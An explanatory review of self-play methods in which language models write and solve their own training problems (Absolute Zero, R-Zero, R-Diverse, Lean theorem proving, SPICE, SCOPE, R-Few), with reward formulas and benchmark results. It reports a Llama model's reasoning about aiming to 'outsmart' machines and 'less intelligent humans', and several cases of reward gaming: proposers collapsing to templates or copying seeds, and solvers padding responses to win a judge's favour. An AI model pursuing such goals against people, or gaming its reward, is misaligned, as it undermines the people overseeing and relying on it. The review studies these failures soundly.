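Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output when run twice. The last check excludes programs with random results, which would be hard to mark. The system stores valid problems. When the model writes a new deduction or abduction problem, its prompt includes several stored ones and an instruction to produce something different. The store began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could have started without it.

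The proposer receives no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Otherwise it receives 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, so the problems that the solver gets right only occasionally bring the highest reward.

### R-Zero

Python cannot check the answers to most questions in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore did without a code executor and let a majority vote among the solver's own answers decide what counts as correct. They used two copies of one base model, one as proposer and one as solver, and a prompt asking for new competition-style mathematics problems. Each round has three stages:

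1. The proposer trains for five steps. The solver answers each of its questions ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how many of the answers match the most common one.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. It earns 1 for giving the majority answer and 0 for anything else.

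The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty if the question shares much of its wording with others in the same batch. Before that penalty, the two systems' rewards compare as follows, with learnability for reference:

| Solve rate p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Learnability p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward peaks at the same point as learnability, while Absolute Zero's favours harder problems. The exact formula may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that Absolute Zero's final accuracy on validation problems fell by 2% when it was given a reward that peaks at 50%.

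More importantly, p is the share of correct answers in Absolute Zero, but only the share that match the solver's most common answer in R-Zero. In R-Zero, then, if the solver makes the same mistake every time, p is 1 and the question looks mastered. If a question is too vague to have an answer and the solver's guesses split evenly between two, p is ½ and the proposer earns the maximum reward.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

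Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The table shows the average of the coding and mathematics scores, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

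The 7B Coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its lead came from coding. In mathematics it averaged 39.1, below three of the models trained on collected mathematics problems, which scored between 41.6 and 45.8.

Absolute Zero trains continuously instead of in separate rounds. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, but the 3B model had levelled off.

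Training the proposer contributed only a small part of the gain. In a test with an ordinary 7B model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the average reached 45.4. Leaving the stored examples out of the prompt caused a larger drop, to 43.8.

The Llama model also produced a worrying passage of reasoning that described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee systems that set their own tasks, although one such passage doesn't show that self-play changed the model's goals.

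The table below shows R-Zero's scores over successive rounds, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks that range from school word problems to olympiad questions. The last column comes from Li, He and colleagues (2026), who later ran the method for five rounds in *R-Diverse*. The other scores come from Huang and colleagues and the *R-Zero* project page.

| Qwen3 base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
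|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 | – |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 | – |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| 8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – | 53.1 |

Every model made most of its gain in the first round. The larger models improved for longer before they also declined, and by the fifth round the 4B model had lost almost all of its gain. Li and colleagues list Language Self-Play, another 2025 method that uses no outside data, among the systems whose early gains level off or reverse.

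For the 4B model, self-written problems could nearly replace a human-built set, but only for a few rounds. Huang and colleagues also trained the same base model on mathematics problems with human-provided answers. It averaged 50.6 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, against 49.9 for R-Zero in the same comparison. Using R-Zero first and the human data afterwards beat the human data alone by 2.35 points. R-Zero also improved general reasoning, although the model had practised only mathematics. After three rounds, its average on three general reasoning benchmarks had risen from 26.3 to 31.2.

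### Problems that only look different

One explanation for the decline is that the proposer runs out of ideas while appearing not to. Consider two questions:

- A farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park has 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels in total. How many cars are there?

The wording differs, but both questions reduce to the same pair of equations and have the same answer, 4. A solver that has mastered the first learns almost nothing from the second. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it would score them as quite different. It also compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can reuse last round's successful questions without losing any reward.

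Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. As R-Zero trained, the share GPT-4o judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. They call this a "diversity illusion" because R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during the same training, which suggested growing variety.

R-Diverse has another language model translate each question into a short program with generic variable names. This removes story details, such as chickens or cars, but keeps the calculation. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists for other questions. The proposer loses reward if a question is too similar to any one earlier question, or too similar on average to all the questions in the system's memory. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set to limit forgetting.

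With these changes, the 4B model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, and the 8B model scored 55.4 and 56.5. The share of equivalent questions fell from 59% to 53%. When Li and colleagues removed both the penalty for resembling earlier questions and the replay of old ones, the 4B model's final score dropped to 49.6, close to R-Zero's best.

These results support the diagnosis, because discouraging hidden repetition prevented the decline throughout the experiment. However, five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, and more than half of the new questions still repeated old ones. The method also works only where a short program can represent what a question asks for. It is another answer to Compton's oatmeal problem, and it uses the calculation to tell questions apart, as Enhanced POET used the ranking of walkers to tell environments apart.

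### Proposers that narrow early

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the narrowing in their runs of R-Zero took place between the first and second rounds. Measures of wording hardly changed, but the number of distinct question types stopped growing.

The questions also became too easy. Between those two rounds, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 50% to 86% for the 4B model and from 71% to 92% for the 8B model, even though the reward was highest at 50%. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell within the difficulty range that R-Zero keeps for training.

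Dineen and colleagues suggest that self-play in games avoids this problem because the rules decide who wins. A Go player has to play well to keep troubling an opponent, but a proposer can reliably confuse a solver with a few templates, without understanding why a question is hard.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, limits the words the proposer can use. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each batch, vocabulary dropout bans a random 15% or 25% of tokens, except those needed for formatting. Because the banned set keeps changing, the proposer cannot keep using one template or one way around the ban.

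After five rounds, the 8B solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics benchmarks with the stricter ban and 39.4 with no ban, barely above the untrained model's 38.9. The 4B model gained a point from the milder ban and lost almost two from the stricter one, so the best level of strictness seems to depend on model size.

A follow-up test confirmed that the questions themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the 8B proposers' final questions, kept only those whose answers an outside model verified, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The 4B model's score rose from 30.1 to 38.2 with the ordinary questions and to 41.3 with those written under the ban.

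Absolute Zero also loses variety during training, despite its reliable verifier. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices when it writes. Entropy fell, leaving the model fewer alternatives to explore, but it fell more slowly when they stopped training the proposer. The proposer remained more varied than the solver throughout, and its questions became steadily harder, so the loop did not simply collapse.

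A stronger proposer alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Dineen and colleagues paired a 4B solver with an 8B proposer, the solver averaged 38.8, compared with 38.3 with a 4B proposer. Adding vocabulary dropout to the unequal pair made the result worse.

### When the majority is wrong

R-Zero has a second problem that greater variety cannot fix. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but the solver answers 12 in six of ten attempts and 15 in the other four. R-Zero treats the majority answer, 12, as correct, so training rewards the six wrong attempts and discourages the four correct ones. The solver may then answer 12 in eight of the next ten attempts. This increased agreement makes the question look easier, although the solver has become worse at it, and nothing in the loop can reveal the error.

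R-Zero's rule for selecting questions adds to the risk, because it keeps questions on which the solver's answers are divided, and the majority answer is often least reliable on those. Discarding questions with very little agreement removes only some of the badly posed ones.

Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers against GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. The majority answer was right for 79% of the first round's training questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. Accuracy fell partly because the questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

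Errors grew faster when one model played both roles. When Google's Gemini judged the majority answers in a separate check, their accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over three rounds with two models, and from 63% to 33% with one. The single model's benchmark score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answers come from Python, so this overconfidence cannot corrupt them.

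However, wrong answers may not be the main cause of R-Zero's decline. The 0.6B model was already at its peak when 71% of the majority answers were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single level of accuracy triggers the decline, and suggest that training a model only on data it generated may itself reduce variety and amplify the model's biases. But wrong answers could still be the main cause if errors harm small models more than large ones.

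Letting the proposer supply the answers doesn't solve the problem either. When Dineen and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. For the 8B model, vocabulary dropout roughly doubled the number of usable questions with correct answers, from 163 to 325, but it increased the number with wrong answers even more.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the general danger. When the model that solves problems, the model that writes them and the method of marking the solutions all adapt to one another, scores inside the loop can look good while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls.

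Several 2026 systems change R-Zero's reward but still rely on its vote rather than an outside check. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps both the reward that peaks at 50% agreement and the penalty for similar wording. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could expose a mistake that only one version makes, but closely related versions may make the same mistakes.

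### New ability or latent ability

The "zero" in R-Zero and Absolute Zero refers only to the training problems. The base models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including code and mathematics, although an R-Zero author told VentureBeat that this kind of AI is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data". Self-play may teach the models something new, or it may only help them use what they already know more reliably.

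Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a test called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost 100% |
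| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training appears to have more than quadrupled the model's ability when it gets one attempt at each problem. But over a hundred attempts, the trained model solves one problem reliably and can no longer solve the other. Researchers call the gain on a single attempt sharpening, because training concentrates the model on answers it could already produce.

Chae and colleagues ran this test on 3B and 7B models trained with Absolute Zero, using coding and mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models' advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that self-play destroyed abilities. The researchers also found no sign that self-play had added abilities.

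They also argue on theoretical grounds that this kind of training cannot make a model produce a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this limit is weak, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. It matters in practice for solutions so unlikely that no feasible number of attempts would find one to reward.

Other results point towards latent ability too:

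- R-Zero's gains came very quickly. The 0.6B model gained more than ten points in its first 15 solver steps and nothing after that.
- The 4B model improved even when about half of the answers it trained on were wrong. Dineen and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar training strengthened a model's existing habits even when the rewards were spurious.
- Absolute Zero helped most where the base model was already strong. The 14B Qwen model gained 13.2 points and the weaker Llama model 3.2.
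- In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, practice on mathematics problems raised the 8B model's score on a medical exam from 41% to 61%, and to 66% with vocabulary dropout. The mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it medicine, so the knowledge was probably there already.

The best early evidence for new ability was transfer from code to mathematics. After training only on its own code problems, Absolute Zero's 7B Coder model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics. Six models trained on code problems collected by people improved by an average of only 0.65. But four of those six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics because of further training, while the Coder model started at 23.9. The two that started from the same Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than Absolute Zero. However, Absolute Zero's final score of 39.1 was only slightly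 above that of the further-trained Qwen, so much of its improvement could have come from bringing out mathematical ability that Qwen had already gained in pretraining.

R-Diverse (2026) offers stronger evidence because its solver kept improving after the initial gains. Li and colleagues saved 200 questions from each round and had GPT-4o supply the answers. The base model solved 39% of the fifth round's questions and the final solver solved 50.5%, with most of that rise coming in the last three rounds. The solver's scores on outside benchmarks also rose. A curriculum that built skills step by step should produce slow progress on increasingly hard questions, but sharpening could also take several rounds.

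A gradual curriculum could in principle overcome the limit that Chae and colleagues describe. If practice on one problem makes a rare method more common, the model may then occasionally solve a harder problem that it would never have solved before, and training can reward that success. POET's walkers learned to cross difficult courses this way after direct training had failed. To show the same for a language model, researchers would need problems that the base model fails in a very large number of attempts and that the trained model later solves. R-Diverse's benchmark scores cannot show this because they measure average success per attempt. All of these experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Absolute Zero's larger models gained more than its smaller ones, so the share of improvement that comes from new rather than latent ability might change with scale.

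## Tying the problem-writer to an outside target

R-Zero and Absolute Zero reward the proposer for writing problems of suitable difficulty, whether or not solving them is useful for anything else. In 2025 and 2026, several groups still had the proposer write the tasks but used material from outside the loop to guide it, such as a list of unsolved theorems, a collection of documents or a few thousand examples written by people.

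### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the proposer a list of theorems to work towards. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so the system avoids R-Zero's problem of wrong majority answers. Lean also simplifies the proposer's job, because a theorem written in it is already a complete task with a verifier.

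The system has three roles:

- The solver tries to prove theorems.
- The conjecturer, which is the proposer, reads a target theorem that the solver has never proved and writes a simpler, related one.
- The guide compares the new theorem with the target and scores it for relevance and clarity.

All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean proofs. The solver and conjecturer keep learning, while the guide stays fixed. Each round has four steps:

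1. The conjecturer writes one new theorem for each unsolved target.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the guide's score.

The difficulty score is 1 − p, as in Absolute Zero. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of that round's new theorems. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4, and sets redundancy to 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the guide's score zero. Otherwise,

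guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, so the difficulty score is 0.75. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a possible 7. Here is how that compares with three other invented cases, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%:

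| New theorem | Proofs in 8 attempts | Difficulty score | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and fairly clear | 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| The same, with an unnecessary assumption | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Relevant, with a very tangled conclusion | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Highly relevant and clear, but still too hard | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A reward based on difficulty alone would favour the tangled theorem over the other three. Before training the conjecturer, the system rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1.

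### A long run on 3,323 theorems

The targets came from a public collection of mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. Translation errors can make a theorem impossible to prove, so Bailey and colleagues removed theorems whose negation another model could prove and those that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable. They also removed easy theorems and took a random sample, which left 3,323 targets.

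They trained for about 200 rounds and tracked the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. To estimate where this share was heading, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts generated so far, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the upper limit the curve approaches as C grows. The curve is halfway between R₀ and A at C = C_mid, and B controls how quickly the curve rises.

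The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. Self-play passed the ordinary method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each.

The comparison with the larger model gives the smaller one an advantage. The small model attempted each target eight times per round for 200 rounds, or about 1,600 times, while training on its successes. The ordinary reinforcement learning run is a fairer comparison because it also trained on these targets and attempted them repeatedly.

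In 4 million attempts, or roughly 1,200 per theorem, that baseline never proved 1,346 of the theorems. Self-play proved almost 10% of them. This comes closer to showing new ability than the R-Zero and Absolute Zero experiments did, since the baseline had failed on these theorems so many times, even as it improved. But self-play had 8 million attempts, and a second run of the baseline would probably also have proved a few theorems that the first one missed. Self-play made steady progress on these theorems from early in the run, so its extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

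All these results concern theorems on the training list. Bailey and colleagues wanted to solve as much of a fixed list as possible, so they did not measure how much the solver improved on held-out theorems.

### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one version, the conjecturer no longer saw the targets and was asked only to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. It produced many theorems that were difficult but solvable, yet the solver proved no more targets than the baseline did. This version also lacked the guide, but removing only the guide did much less harm, so the targets probably mattered more.

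Without the guide, the conjecturer wrote more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets. After about 4 million attempts, the new theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

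The guide prevented this collapse but had a small effect on the number of theorems proved. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1 points. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, which suggests a real benefit, but the 1.6-point gap is too close to the fitting error to say how large the benefit is.

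The curve also assumes a ceiling, because A is part of the formula. It can help us compare methods, but we can't use it to determine whether learning would have continued without limit. That was impossible anyway, because the list of theorems was fixed.

Another version froze the conjecturer, which rules out collapse because the conjecturer never learns to exploit its reward. This version beat the baseline but did worse than both versions that trained the conjecturer on the targets. The solver gradually mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen conjecturer could write, leaving fewer useful ones.

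AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also uses a frozen conjecturer. When it faces a hard problem, the conjecturer, a Gemini model, writes variants for it to train on before it returns to the original. Bailey and colleagues' result suggests that the supply of variants will eventually run out, but this could take much longer with Gemini, which is a far more capable problem-writer than a 7-billion-parameter model. AlphaProof also needs the variants to last only until it solves the original problem.

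The solver's training algorithm also mattered. With CISPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same theorem, the solver soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt at a given theorem. It therefore proved the theorem either always or never, so few theorems earned the conjecturer any reward. The final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO without a conjecturer. The four-step method described above kept the solver's proofs varied enough for the conjecturer to learn.

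People contributed the targets and the guide's scoring rules. Bailey and colleagues developed the rules during a long trial run by reading the generated theorems and adding penalties for any flaws they found. They expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

### Rewarding measured progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured whether generated problems were useful, whereas a guide can only judge whether they look useful. In their system, SOAR, a teacher model writes problems, a student model trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a set of hard problems. If a group of new problems raises the student's accuracy on the hard set from 1% to 4%, for example, the reward is 0.03.

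SOAR is designed for cases where ordinary training makes no progress because the model never succeeds. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* uses mathematics benchmark problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher therefore has to find easier problems that help the model learn to solve these, much as POET found courses on which walkers learned to stand up.

Measuring progress this way takes a lot of computation, because the system has to train a copy of the student for each group of problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes a reimplementation of SOAR that needed 16 short training runs for every update to the teacher. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours, and the model's coding and mathematics scores were lower at the end than at the start. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than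 of how well it works.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) also begins with failures, but it breaks each hard problem into smaller ones. A set of smaller problems counts as useful if a student model does better on the original problem after seeing the set with its solutions. The hard problems included 1,250 that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight attempts. *MagicBeanStalk* reports that the gains carried over to these original problems.

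A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed eight times. SOAR requires 128 failures, so it is a much stricter test of whether new problems can help a model learn what it otherwise could not.

These methods are still limited by what the teacher can write. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes the plateau in earlier systems to the teacher's limitations. It also points out that the easy problems in human-built collections often don't prepare a model for the hard ones. Its approach generates easier versions of the hard problems as preparation.

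### Matching reference problems

CompassPlay's method estimates a problem's usefulness without training a copy of the solver. It uses gradients, which describe how to change each of a model's weights to reduce the model's error on an example. If a new problem and a set of reference problems call for similar changes, practising the new problem should also help with the reference problems.

Let g be the gradient for a new problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the average gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the error on the reference problems by approximately η × (g · g_ref), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This product also grows with the size of g, so CompassPlay divides by the lengths of both gradients:

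reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

The result is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Real gradients have billions of entries, but two are enough to show why the division matters. Suppose g_ref is (1, 0):

| New problem's gradient | Length | Product with g_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

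The first problem has the larger product only because its gradient is longer. The second gets the higher reward because its gradient points closer to the desired direction.

In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* kept Absolute Zero's training loop and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 competition mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The solver practised only on code. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training.

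| Version | Coding benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% | – |
| Only the solver's reward | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The last two rows each average three runs. CompassPlay's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, which is larger than its average lead of 2.7 points over Absolute Zero. Calculating the gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay's lead was only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Thirty-two well-chosen problems may help steer a proposer, but the evidence for a large benefit is weak.

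CompassPlay's other experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems and a different anchor. The conjecturer read a seed theorem that the solver had already proved, and earned more reward when the new theorem's gradient matched that of the seed's proof. It soon learned to copy the seed. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies. A check at iteration 39 found that 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

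Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the seed's nearly eliminated the copying. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 when the conjecturer's reward depended only on difficulty. CompassPlay reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. But it proved only 21 more in the next 57 iterations. Progress was already so slow that a small lead in theorems looked like a large saving in time. Each method also had only one run.

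### Questions drawn from documents

Lean theorems and short programs cover only a small part of what people want language models to do. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to extend self-play to other subjects. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Unlike in R-Zero, the proposer therefore has information that the solver lacks.

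The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. In one example, the passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it invented a planet with a moon that produced perfect eclipses and asked how far away the planet's star must be, which required the solver to compare ratios.

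SPICE trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 640 iterations with 20,000 documents. This raised the model's average score on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%. In the same tests, R-Zero reached 39.5% and Absolute Zero 40.7%. Using a fixed 32-billion-parameter model as the proposer raised the score to 43.0%. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them.

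Liu and colleagues also tested saved copies of the model against one another. From step 200 to step 640, newer proposers reduced a fixed solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, while newer solvers raised their success rate against a fixed proposer from 55% to 85%. Both roles therefore kept improving, although harder questions are not necessarily more useful.

The choice of documents affected what the model learned. It averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning when trained with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents. Liu and colleagues call the supply of documents "near-inexhaustible", but a run with 128 documents per iteration would use each of the 20,000 about four times on average. SPICE doesn't need people to write questions, but it still relies on human knowledge because people wrote the documents.

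*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing a plan or a long explanation. A proposer writes tasks from Wikipedia articles, and a solver searches for information before responding. A frozen copy of the original model acts as judge. It reads the source article, writes a list of criteria for each task and checks whether the solver's response meets them.

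The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, as graded by a separate OpenAI model. The last column gives results for ordinary reinforcement learning on about 9,000 prompts collected by people.

| Model | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
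| OLMo-3 7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

SCOPE roughly matched training on the collected prompts and also improved short factual answers, a task not included in its training. But each model gained least in the third iteration, the last in the experiment. With a frozen proposer, the gains stopped after the first iteration, a result similar to Bailey and colleagues' in Lean.

The judge had to be protected from both the proposer and the solver. Without checks on its tasks, the proposer wrote generic ones unrelated to the article. The solver's responses grew longer and longer unless length was penalized, because the judge tended to score longer responses higher. Kwan and colleagues found that the judge's main weakness was writing good criteria rather than applying them, so documents do not remove the need for a capable verifier.

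### A few thousand human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small amount of human-labelled data to R-Zero. Their system, R-Few, uses either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 question-answer pairs (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The proposer gets zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time.

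Yu and colleagues compared several methods by their average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner, in the last row, is a model trained on the whole collection.

| Method | Outside material | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
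| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few did slightly better than General-Reasoner with the larger model while using a twentieth of the examples, but it remained well behind with the smaller one. The results do not show how much of R-Few's performance came from steering the proposer, because the solver also trained directly on the human examples and gave them extra weight.

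R-Few appeared to prevent the decline in varied wording seen in R-Zero. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions became much longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in both length and variety. However, the measure covers only wording, so it could miss the hidden repetition that Li and colleagues found in R-Zero. R-Few also delayed R-Zero's plateau but did not eliminate it.

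### When the set of proved theorems could keep growing

None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether self-play can continue indefinitely. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask what that would require. They model all possible theorems as a network, connecting two theorems if every solver of the kind being trained would have similar success rates on both.

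Their idealised loop starts with theorems whose proofs are known:

1. Train the solver until its success rate is at least q on nearly all of the current theorems, with a share ε of exceptions.
2. Move from each theorem to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. Keep the neighbours that the solver can prove at least q/2 of the time, and record their proofs.
4. Train a new solver on these theorems and repeat.

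The third step relies on Chen and Li's assumption that success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most q/2. If q is 60%, a solver that has mastered one theorem can prove a neighbouring theorem at least 30% of the time. At a 30% success rate, ten attempts have about a 97% chance of producing a proof.

Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on how well the network is connected. The condition is that every finite group of theorems, however large, has many connections leading out of it. If a random move follows each connection with equal probability, the number of outgoing connections must be at least 1/κ of the total number of connections counted from the theorems in the group, for some fixed κ. The number of theorems the solver can prove after t rounds is then at least a constant times

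((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

The guaranteed minimum grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). In an infinite network where every theorem has four neighbours and no path loops back, κ can be 2. With ε = 0.05, the minimum then grows by a factor of (0.95/0.875)², or about 18%, per round.

If the theorems instead form a single line, a stretch of a thousand connects to other theorems only at its two ends. The condition fails, and the loop can reach at most two theorems beyond that stretch in each round.

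The conclusion rests on strong assumptions:

- The network is infinite, and the condition on outgoing connections holds everywhere in it.
- The conjecturer can always find a theorem's neighbours, which means it already knows how to take a useful small step.
- A solver that has mastered one theorem can make progress on its neighbours. Chen and Li acknowledge that standard learning theory does not guarantee this, because the neighbours may lie outside the training data.
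- The solver can always learn nearly all of the current theorems, with the same number of training examples in every round. A real model might run out of capacity, as POET's walkers with fixed networks seem to have done.

The second and third assumptions take for granted much of what the experiments were meant to achieve. Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer did not reliably take useful small steps until it had targets and a guide.

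A large number of proved theorems, like a large number of mazes, does not necessarily show much ability. Chen and Li therefore propose counting every theorem within a few steps of one the solver can prove instead. By this measure, a solver that can prove theorems from many areas scores higher than one that can prove the same number from a single area.

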